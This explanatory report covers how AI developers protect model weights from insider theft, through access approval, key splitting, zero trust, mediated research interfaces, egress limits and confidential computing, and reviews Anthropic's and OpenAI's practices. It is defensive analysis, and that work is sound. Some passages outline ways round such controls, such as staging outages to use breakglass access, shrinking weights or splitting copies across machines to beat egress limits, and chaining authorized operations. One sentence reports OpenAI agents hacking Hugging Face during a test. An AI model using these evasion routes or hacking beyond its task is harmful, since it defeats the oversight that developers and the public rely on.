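Temporary access does more against intruders than against insiders. An engineer with standing access can copy weights during all 8,760 hours of the year. One who gets ten eight-hour grants a year can do so for only 80 hours, less than 1 percent of the year. An intruder who steals the account at a random moment will almost always find it without access, and will have to wait or make a request that a colleague may question. Microsoft gives a similar reason for removing standing access from its most powerful administrator accounts, since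 having to request access slows attackers and creates signals that defenders can detect. A dishonest engineer, however, can choose to copy the weights during one of the grants.

The US government expects something similar of its suppliers. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, lists just-in-time authorization among the security indicators in its *Identity and Access Management* (2026).

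### Enforcing approval by workflow or by split keys

A company can enforce approval with a *workflow*, in which software blocks an action, such as copying a file, until a second person approves it. A rule in a staff handbook wouldn't stop the copying by itself. Workflows are quick, and one approval service can cover many kinds of request. But anyone who can change the approval software, or the permissions on the underlying storage, can bypass the workflow, so the administrators who run it must also be subject to controls.

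The company can also encrypt the weights and split the key into shares held by different people, so that nobody can decrypt the weights alone. In a *threshold scheme*, a set number of shares is enough to recover the key. For example, any two of the three shares recover the key in a 2-of-3 scheme.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people so that no one of them can reconstruct it alone. In the simplest version, the key is a number S, and a random number r sets the slope of the line y = S + r × x. Each person's share is the height of the line at a different value of x. If S is 7 and r is 5, the shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22. Together, the first two holders can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its height at x = 0 is 7, which is the key. The first holder alone knows only that S + r = 12, and any value of S fits some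 value of r. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible key equally likely to someone with a single share.

Giving a third person a share of the key makes it available more often. If each holder is unreachable 10 percent of the time, a key that needs both of two people is unavailable 19 percent of the time, while a key that needs any two of three people is unavailable 2.8 percent of the time. But the third share also raises the number of pairs who could conspire from one to three.

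In the simplest version of key splitting, a machine has to put the key back together, and anyone who controls that machine at the time can keep the key. Approval workflows don't have this weakness. The people who hold the parts of the key also can't see what happens to the weights after decryption. Splitting keys therefore works better for rare operations, such as opening a backup or replacing a master key, than for protecting a checkpoint that researchers use every day.

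Thiergart and colleagues accept either method in the SL5 draft and don't specify how many shares a key should have. Their dual-authorization control builds on the catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tells organizations to require two people's approval for privileged commands of their choice. They ask AI developers to focus this control on operations that involve protected models or the encryption keys that guard them. A heavily vetted person, whom the draft calls a *custodian*, must take part in each operation on weights. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network.

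The draft gives the limits of private vetting as its reason for dual authorization. Those limits are a good argument for a second person, but they also apply to the custodians. A state that can get one agent through a company's vetting may be able to get a second through, and it can tell from the custodian rule which employees to target. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, but this only helps if a developer has enough custodians to rotate.

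Any approval system also needs an emergency bypass, which engineers call *breakglass* access. At Google, even emergency access to the most sensitive services needs another person's approval, unless the company has locked itself out. Google keeps the keys for that exception offline, on tamper-resistant hardware. Czapiński and Wolafka describe a looser arrangement, in which an engineer can ask to act alone if the approval service is down, and the request should probably alert security staff.

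Breakglass access gives a thief a reason to cause an outage. An engineer who can make the approval service fail may be able to copy weights alone while everyone else is busy repairing it. Restoring a service rarely requires sending weights out of the company, so a developer could let engineers restart machines alone in an emergency and still block them from exporting weights.

### Zero trust

Many companies used to check people at the edge of the network and trust whoever was inside. An intruder who got past the edge could move from one system to the next. Companies adopt zero trust to prevent this.

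*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207, 2020) sets out the doctrine of protecting every data source and computing service and securing all communication, wherever it comes from. Access to one system lasts only for a session and doesn't carry over to another system. The decision to grant access can depend on behaviour, such as a request at an unusual hour, as well as on identity and device. A *policy engine* makes the decision, a *policy administrator* opens or closes the connection, and a *policy enforcement point* stands between the user and the system.

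Google built BeyondCorp, an early large zero-trust system. Barrett and colleagues illustrate it with a network socket in a conference room. Somebody who plugs a laptop into that socket gets no more access than they would from anywhere else on the internet.

Zero trust mostly helps against intruders. A dishonest engineer with the right account, an approved laptop and a legitimate role passes every check. Only a strict policy on what that role may do limits the engineer, and policies depend on accurate records. If a staff database still lists someone on the training team six months after they moved to marketing, the policy engine will still give them the training team's access. Barrett and colleagues therefore want companies to review the systems that supply this information.

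They also describe an exception to the rule that access doesn't depend on a person's location. If the authorization system fails and wrongly locks everyone out, a few engineers can fix it from specific rooms with extra physical security.

### Why AI research is harder to control

Google's strictest controls suit mature services that change in predictable ways. Google generally requires production software to be built from code that a colleague has reviewed. It acknowledges that this rule can slow early development and experiments that involve no sensitive data, so some jobs always run without it. AI researchers also change their code often, sometimes several times a day, but their experiments may use model weights, so an exemption for non-sensitive data wouldn't cover them.

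Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by dividing the network. Inside *weight enclaves*, the isolated areas where programs can read protected weights directly, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and nobody may write code interactively. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models can try out unreviewed code in confined environments. This division is sensible for people who mainly need the model's outputs, but much harder on those who study its internal workings, where each result suggests a small change to the program. If 50 such researchers each make ten changes a day, reviewers face 500 changes a day and will have little time for each.

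A reviewer who looks at one change at a time can also miss a theft split into harmless-looking pieces. Current hardware protections have the same weakness. The draft notes that they can't stop an attacker from combining individually authorized operations to get data out.

A training run can last for weeks, while a Google engineer's temporary access usually ends within a day. To keep the run from stopping when an engineer's access expires, the job uses a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program. The account needs access to the weights for as long as the job runs, which amounts to standing access. Microsoft is replacing long-lived passwords for such accounts with credentials that its systems manage automatically, according to Microsoft's summary of its progress, which makes a stolen credential less useful. But an engineer who can change the job's code doesn't need to steal its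 credential, because the job will run the new code with its own permissions. So for service accounts, a second person's review of code changes matters more than an expiry time.

The clusters are also large and shared. Google sorts its jobs into four classes by sensitivity and tries to run each class on separate machines, because someone who breaks out of one job may be able to attack another on the same machine. Google says it still uses its machines efficiently. An AI developer may find that harder, because expensive chips reserved for jobs that use its best model will sometimes sit idle while other researchers wait.

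Data also moves among thousands of chips during training, far too fast for a person to approve each transfer. The SL5 draft would have the chips check one another instead. Before exchanging data, each chip would prove cryptographically its identity and that it is running authorized firmware, without relying on its host computer. A person would approve the job once, at the start, so the value of that approval depends on how well the reviewer understands what the job will do.

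### What Google and Microsoft have measured

Microsoft's figures come from its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set a target of continuous least privilege for 100 percent of applications and users, and its *Securing our future* (2026) gives the latest figures. Google's figures come from the two talks by its engineers.

| Source | What the company counted | Result |
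|---|---|---|
| Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019 | Outages that the Zero Touch Prod controls could have prevented or made less severe | About 13% of those in scope |
| Beekley and Bird, 2022 | One team's use of manual commands that need a colleague's approval | Half the previous year's |
| Beekley and Bird, 2022 | Members of that team with standing access to act alone | 0 |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Progress of its programme to reduce high-privilege applications | 78% complete |
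| Microsoft, July 2026 | Pairs of users and devices with sign-in that resists phishing | 99.97% |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | Isolation of credentials that could let an attacker cross from one environment to another | 98.7% |

These are the companies' own figures. They mostly concern outages and coverage, and none of them counts thefts prevented.

Zero Touch Prod is Google's rule that every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check first, or use audited emergency access. Google reached the 13 percent figure by analysing a sample of its reports on past outages and extrapolating to the rest. This meant judging whether the controls would have helped in each case, and the people promoting the controls had an interest in the answer. Even so, Czapiński and Wolafka's claim that the savings from fewer outages were significantly higher than the cost of adoption matters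 to a developer comparing access design with rescreening, because rescreening doesn't prevent the typing mistakes that can cause outages. If those savings offset part of the cost of access controls, protection against theft costs less than the security budget suggests. However, Google gave no amounts, and a research cluster may have fewer costly outages to prevent than a company that serves billions of people.

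Czapiński and Wolafka also made a calculation similar to the earlier probability model, but for accidents. If each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has about a 1.4 percent chance of causing at least one, and 100 such teams, or 1,400 engineers, have a more than 75 percent chance. The calculation supports reducing access, but it does not show how much risk Google removed, because they assumed the 0.1 percent for illustration.

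Beekley and Bird count people and requests, so their results are closer to what an AI developer needs to know. Their team halved its manual commands in the year it began enforcing the four-step order as policy. But they describe only their own team and stress that practices vary across Google.

The few cases that Microsoft's percentages leave out may be the ones that matter. If a company had a million pairs of users and devices, 99.97 percent coverage would leave out 300, and an attacker would look for those. Microsoft has also made slower progress on permissions than on sign-in. Eighteen months after it set the 100 percent target, it was still working through the last fifth of its high-privilege programme. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three close to it and twelve with significant progress.

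Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into its security initiative. Access control was only part of that work, and Microsoft has far more systems than any AI developer. The initiative included 98,000 hardened devices for reaching sensitive live systems, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). A developer with 20 people who may copy weights would need a few dozen such devices.

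Developers have no record of thefts that never happen, so they will have to measure their defences indirectly. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how many people belong to privileged groups and how often staff use emergency access when there is no emergency. An AI developer could count the people who can copy its best model's weights without anyone else's approval, and check the figure by asking a few engineers to try.

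## Research interfaces that keep raw weights out of reach

Many of the people who can copy a company's weights will be researchers. The company can cut the number of people with this access from 200 to 20, as in the earlier example, only if the other 180 can still do their work. RAND argues that mediated interfaces can make the trade-off between restricting access and supporting research much less severe. How much they help depends on what each researcher needs from the model.

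### Which research needs the weights

Someone comparing a model's answers to different prompts only needs to send text and read the replies, as a customer does. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it requires changing something on the server. An interpretability researcher wants to read *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular piece of text, and often wants to overwrite some of them to see how the answer changes. Unlike weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. A researcher working on the architecture wants to change the calculation itself.

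| Research task | What the researcher sends | What comes back | Can an interface replace access to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling outputs | Prompts | Text, sometimes with probabilities | Yes, customers already work this way |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and settings | Error figures and sample answers | Yes, for the training methods it supports |
| Reading activations | Text and a list of places to read | Chosen activations, or a summary of them | Yes, if the host limits how much it returns |
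| Changing activations | Text and the calculations to insert | The model's altered answer | Yes, if the host restricts the calculations |
| Altering the architecture | New model code | Measurements of performance | Only for small changes |

Architecture research is the hardest case because a large change usually makes the old weights useless, so the researcher has to train a new model. Much of this work can start on small models whose theft would do little harm. But in a full-size training run, the new code has to run on the machines that produce the valuable weights, so somebody has to review it.

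### Fine-tuning from a distance

Tinker, a commercial service from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how much training a researcher can do without holding the model. It gives users basic functions such as *forward_backward*, which runs their examples through the model and calculates how each trainable number should change to reduce the error, and *sample*, which generates text from the model. To train a model by reinforcement learning, for example, a researcher can sample answers, score them on a laptop and send the scores back for the next round of training. Early users trained models to prove theorems and do chemistry reasoning tasks.

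Tinker works with open-source models, so it has no secret weights to protect. But Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that AI companies could use the same design to reduce how many of their own researchers, human or AI, have direct access to a model. (An API is an interface through which programs send requests to one another.)

Tinker trains a small add-on called a *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, instead of retraining the whole model. Suppose one layer's weights form a table W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B with 8,000 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 8,000 columns. The layer then uses W + B × A in place of W. Together, A and B hold 256,000 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as W.

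Because every user shares the same base weights, W, the server can process many people's requests together, which Redwood Research calls a huge efficiency boost. A developer that adopted this design might need fewer chips as well as reduce access to the weights. This only helps if LoRA is good enough for the experiment. Thinking Machines has argued that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for many common uses, though the company also sells such a service. Researchers studying how full retraining changes a model would still need another form of access.

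### How a remote interpretability service works

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools that show researchers what happens inside a model, which training and sampling functions don't. NNsight is a programming library that runs on the researcher's computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that keeps large models loaded on shared machines and runs NNsight experiments on those models.

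The interface's developers built it to save researchers money and effort, since a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of chip memory just to load. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those written since February 2023 still studied small, weak models, even though much better ones were free to download.

One of their examples uses Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher writes three lines of code that set three neurons in one layer to 10 and return the model's output. This change inverts the meaning of the output, so the model may continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

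NNsight turns these lines into an *intervention graph* instead of running them on the researcher's computer. The graph lists small calculations and the points where each one connects to the model. Some connections copy a value out of the model's calculation, and others put a changed value back in. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, along with the prompt, and NDIF passes both to the machines that hold the model. If the model is too big for one machine, each machine gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.

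The machines then run the model as usual up to the chosen layer, overwrite the three neurons as the graph specifies, and continue from there. A graph can't feed a value from a late layer back into an earlier one during the same run, because that would create a loop. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving, in this case the final output.

NNsight covers 217 basic mathematical operations. Researchers can combine them to train small add-on models or make some changes to the architecture, such as swapping in a different *attention mechanism* (the part of a model that relates words to one another). Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool from 2021, instead let researchers run any code they liked. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this made it unsafe for several people to share a copy of the model, so each user needed a separate one. Allowing arbitrary code also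 increases the risk of insider theft, because a program running next to the weights can read them.

NDIF itself would not keep weights secret. The National Deep Inference Fabric's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists open models like Llama-3.1-405B, so the service has little reason to stop a user from saving the weights. Its safeguards mainly keep one user's experiment from damaging another's. A developer with secret weights would have to reject graphs that save them, which is fairly easy, and graphs whose outputs could be used to work them out, which is much harder. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies with closed models could adopt their system and still keep the weights secret, but they tested it only on open models.

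The same tests suggest that working remotely need not be slow. The team used *activation patching*, a standard interpretability experiment that replaces some of a model's activations with others and measures the effect. They tested models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, both on a dedicated computing node and through NDIF. Loading time on the dedicated node grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF users hardly waited because the models were already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, but the remote experiment was still faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Staff at an AI company would gain less, since their employer probably keeps its main models loaded anyway.

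The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back to the server. The two were about equally fast for ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because it made the changes on the server. This also meant that NDIF sent less data out.

### RAND's advice on hardening an interface

The narrowest interface RAND suggests for SL3 offers only a few functions, which the security team has reviewed. For a model that serves customers, the interface could simply accept text and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests one function that runs inputs through the model and returns the final layer's results, and another that carries corrections from the final layer back to the inputs.

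Reviewers have to consider what somebody could learn by calling a function thousands of times. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight, which looks harmless but will reveal the whole model if an engineer keeps calling it. RAND also warns against letting people run the model with any *loss function* (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) and see the result, because an engineer could write one that reveals the weights. This is awkward for anyone copying Tinker's design, because researchers like to choose their own training methods, and the security team has to check what the interface returns more carefully as it gives them more freedom.

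RAND suggests a quota of about 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher who runs their own code under an egress limit. That is plenty for text and charts but very little for raw activations. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. One token then yields 3.2 megabytes of activations, so about 310 tokens, less than a page of text, would use up the month's quota. Researchers would have to do their analysis next to the model and take away only averages, graphs and a few examples.

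Some of RAND's experts thought that output limits would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others expected the limits to harm it severely. Both could be right about different teams, since much depends on whether the environment includes the analysis software a team needs.

Even without the weights, someone who collects enough of a model's ordinary answers can train another model to imitate it, which is called *distillation*. RAND therefore wants developers to monitor for suspicious patterns of queries and block them, though it considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than its other measures. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that the SL5 draft should protect.

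### Research inside a Weight Enclave

The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in its Weight Enclaves, which changes researchers' daily work. An interpretability researcher might write an experiment on the wider network, try it on a less sensitive model there, and then submit the code for testing and signing before it could run on the protected model. Programs inside the enclave would process the results before any left, for instance by combining thousands of measurements into one table. The draft suggests such processing to save outgoing bandwidth, which a hardware device limits.

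Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Transfers above the bandwidth limit must be made on encrypted physical media. A developer with research teams in two cities could let them share one enclave through its interface, or have someone carry a copy of the model to a second enclave, which would need the same protection.

NNsight's approach might reduce the amount of code review. A company could test and sign the 217 operations once and then let researchers combine them freely, so reviewers would not have to check the 500 daily changes in the earlier example. But under the draft, companies should also stop attackers from combining authorized operations, and an intervention graph is a combination of authorized operations.

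The draft describes two possible remedies. A chip's built-in software could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the company could merge several operations into one larger program, known as a *fused kernel*, after verifying that it doesn't leak data. Both remedies suit a service that repeats the same calculation for every customer. Interpretability researchers want a different calculation each time, so they would again have to wait for approval. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these methods are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability.

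### Confidential computing and attestation

An interface doesn't restrain an administrator who has full control of the machine behind it. While a model runs, its weights are normally unencrypted in memory, where the administrator can read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, and blocks the rest of the machine from reading what's inside. The weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only there.

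Whoever sends the weights needs to know that the protected area is genuine and running the right software. *Attestation* provides cryptographic proof of this. In a typical design, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts up, then signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. A separate server checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software, and releases the decryption key only if they match. If an administrator has altered the software, even slightly, the fingerprint changes and the weights stay encrypted.

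Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has listed publicly. Apple also left remote shells and interactive debugging tools off these servers so that its administrators can't use them to read customers' data. In 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published work on confidential inference, which would protect customers' prompts and the model's weights. Both projects are designed for servers that answer requests, where the software changes slowly. In a research cluster, somebody would have to update the list of approved software every time an experiment needed new code.

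Attestation proves only which software is running. Approved software will pass even if it has a function that leaks weights. RAND therefore attaches conditions to confidential computing at SL4. The protected area must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It must run only audited and signed code, which may return only the model's answer. It must also withstand physical attacks, which confidential computing on AI chips did not do when RAND published its study in 2024.

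Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the hardware. Chip makers' threat models excluded physical attacks. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks both depended on a protected area in the host computer's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the AI chip's contents. They want the AI chip to control its own memory and block the host's access to it, even when an administrator has full privileges. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works this way, which suggests that the idea is feasible. But new hardware features take years to develop, so in their draft they advise AI companies to approach chip makers while chips are still being designed.

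At SL5, RAND imagines a sealed device that holds the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but cannot release them. Banks and internet companies protect their most important encryption keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. RAND knew of no version for AI models, and *AI Security Priorities* still lists a tamper-proof weight module as something to develop. Until one exists, a developer has to rely on software, isolated networks and imperfect chips. These can stop an ordinary employee from copying a model, even if they wouldn't stop a state that can tamper with the hardware.

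### What researchers give up

Debugging is harder without direct access, which lets a researcher stop a program halfway, look at a number and try something else. NNsight runs nothing until the whole experiment is ready, though it can catch some mistakes beforehand by checking that the sizes and types of the data fit together. A Weight Enclave would be much slower. If testing and signing took four hours and an experiment needed five corrections, the researcher would spend 20 working hours, or two and a half days, waiting. With direct access, the same corrections might take an afternoon. Trying the code on a smaller model first would catch many of the errors, but not those that appear only at full size.

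Some experiments won't fit the interface. A researcher might want to edit activations with a program of their own that can't run on the server. The model would then have to pause at the chosen layer while the activations travelled to the researcher's computer and back, as they do in Petals. The developer could add a function for each such experiment, but the security team would have to check each new function and how it might combine with the older ones.

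Researchers in this position will ask for exceptions, and a developer under competitive pressure may grant them. If 20 of the 180 people who lost access regained it through exceptions, the number who could copy the weights would double from 20 to 40, and the expected number of attempts would also double.

RAND's third kind of interface is for such researchers. It is a room with computers that have no outside connections, where they can run any code and look at anything, including the weights. They can't bring in or take out phones, drives or other electronics, so they can remove roughly what they can remember or write down. RAND calls this promising for the most flexible research but admits that it costs more and is hard to scale, and that finding hidden devices may get harder over time. The inconvenience has the advantage that researchers who asked for an exception mainly to save time will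 probably go back to their previous interface, while those who really need raw weights will put up with the room.

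## What AI developers say they have put in place

In July 2023, Anthropic argued that nobody should have standing access to production-critical systems, and that a coworker should approve each request for temporary access. It thought even new AI companies without large budgets could manage this. It also suggested that governments make these controls a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. At the time, Anthropic was still putting the controls in place itself.

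In October 2024 Anthropic listed the safeguards it planned for its next security level, though it didn't commit to them. The list is still on the page where the company logs changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic intended to end persistent high-privilege access to model weights, give researchers tools that don't expose the weights, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It also planned clearance levels for staff and a programme to encourage employees to report insider risks.

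Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic hadn't established that the new model needed ASL-3 but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls and describes some of them. An employee who needs the model's weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization. The permission then expires automatically.

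Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing code in the repositories that hold weights and security systems. Engineers must sign changes cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviews. Claude helps review routine changes, such as minor updates to code that has already passed review. This saves time, but a dishonest engineer could get a harmless change approved and add a harmful line in a later update, so the company depends on Claude to detect it.

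Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, which suggests that some people or systems could still get round some controls. The measures it chose to describe do not include the researchers' tools from the 2024 plan or repeated background checks. This list of measures is incomplete, but nearly everything on it is access design rather than rescreening.

Anthropic had 5.2 percent of its employees working on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. In explaining a later version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that it had achieved ASL-3 with a reasonable burden on its operations.

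### How an egress limit buys time

Most of the ASL-3 controls that Anthropic describes are common at security-conscious companies. Anthropic considers its limit on the rate of data egress more experimental. Under such a limit, the time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the permitted rate. At 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

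| Permitted rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | All |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | All |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 43% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 4% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 0.4% |

The limit gives the security team time to notice the theft and stop it. If the team notices within a day, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second will have only a small fragment of the model.

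A thief can cut the 23 days to about six by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the file a quarter of the size. If the company limits each machine separately, a thief who controls ten machines can take a tenth of the full-size file from each and finish in a little over two days. The company therefore has to limit the total flow of data out of the environment.

A developer can't set its limit on total outgoing data too low, because it has to send answers to customers. Suppose a model's servers send out a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 4 megabytes a second of ordinary text, enough to carry the full weights in under six days if a thief could disguise them as answers. A research cluster doesn't serve customers, so it can have a much lower limit. The developer also has to send finished models to the data centres that run them, and whoever controls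 that approved route may be able to avoid the limit.

In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary and did not say what rate they allowed. It expected to eventually set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish the theft before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Setting up the limits had already forced the company to learn how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

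### Which insiders Anthropic left out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 14 May 2025, divides insiders by their access. A *basic* insider cannot get into the systems that process model weights. A *sophisticated* insider has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state from the scope of ASL-3.

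Here "sophisticated" refers to a person's permissions, regardless of skill. In the earlier example, all 20 people who can still copy weights would be sophisticated insiders, even if one of them tried to steal the weights clumsily and on impulse. Two-party authorization therefore restricts people against whom Anthropic did not claim to be secure. It also helps against criminal groups that take over such a person's account, and Anthropic did claim to be secure against those groups.

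Before this change, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explains the change in the log at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic mainly feared that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards, and it thought a *jailbreak* (a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk.

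The point about jailbreaks is stronger than the one about numbers. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but one thief could post the weights online, where anyone with enough computing power could use them.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Later in 2025, Habryka argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, without an exception for those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all offer Claude from their data centres. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. He didn't think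 Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he wanted its written policy to match its practice.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where the company deploys its models, including the cloud. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, the company requires outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model.

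Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that Habryka's scenario was out of scope anyway. He read "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorized access, and the policy had excluded the sophisticated ones in May. Habryka estimated that this reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to weights.

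Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorized access to the *weights*, while the policy refers to access to *systems that process* the weights. A data-centre manager may have access to those systems but not to the weights. Karnofsky asked around but wrote that he still wasn't sure why the policy used that wording. Habryka pointed out that under Karnofsky's narrower reading, most data-centre managers were not sophisticated insiders, so the promise about corporate espionage would apply to them after all. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but he wasn't confident.

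Another commenter defended the cloud providers by describing Amazon's Nitro servers, whose design gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking it. The weaknesses that Thiergart and colleagues found in AI chips give his objection some support. NCC Group's review is outside evidence about Amazon's design, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic's weights are protected on every partner's machines.

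Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. By version 3.4, in July, it had removed the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders without replacing them with a clearer distinction.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The recommendations go much further. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest access would get little help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive.

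Zvi welcomed this recommendation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The part about the chief executive, however, is meant to stop people from using internal models for forbidden purposes, not from copying weights. Against theft, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. The research organisation GovAI says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards but now treats SL4 as advice to the industry. Anthropic therefore recommends strong protection against the most trusted insiders but does not promise to provide it alone.

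Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets out public goals that the company doesn't treat as binding. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. This resembles continuous vetting, but it would cover what people do on the company's systems instead of their finances or criminal records. It would work best with an egress limit to slow copying, since an alarm raised after two days can't stop a theft that takes half an hour.

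Anthropic has also tested how much extreme security would slow its work. Its *Previous goals* (2026) traces the project from February, when the company proposed a small mock research environment with isolated networks. In May it postponed the first phase to September to speed up more general security improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell, though it had given little attention to physical security. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon. Other developers would benefit from knowing the size of the drop in productivity, but the October update gives no figure.

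Anthropic is also building its own data centres, and in October it added a goal for their physical security. Having its own data centres could make it less dependent on other companies' staff, but it would have to screen and supervise more technicians itself.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In November 2026, The Indian Express carried the same Reuters investigation of OpenAI's security that AsiaOne ran. OpenAI replied that the weights and much of its most sensitive work are outside the main code repository, but this addresses only part of what employees told Reuters. Five people said the company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where a determined insider could find crucial information. OpenAI and one of the five said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

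Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the *sandboxes* (closed environments) where researchers test new models, and that nobody consistently checked these changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Outsiders have tested some of these defences uninvited. Hacktron AI, a security company, said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems including the main repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Reuters did not report that the researchers accessed model weights. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it stores the weights elsewhere, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers may not have looked for them.

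Anthropic faced a similar claim in October. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had accessed Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details about models. Anthropic said the data consisted of some business contacts and basic account records.

OpenAI has also tightened its systems because of its own models' hacking abilities. In July, its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, and early signs that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking, as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the changes included tighter network access and permissions across OpenAI's research systems. These measures could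 also restrain staff, since an engineer who tampers with a training job's code can do less with it if the job has fewer permissions.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a company-wide security sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered hundreds of systems. The sprint grew into a partly automated process that finds flaws, gives each one an owner and tests the repairs. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman writes of investing in foundational controls, by which he means getting the basics right. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI said in a blog post that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

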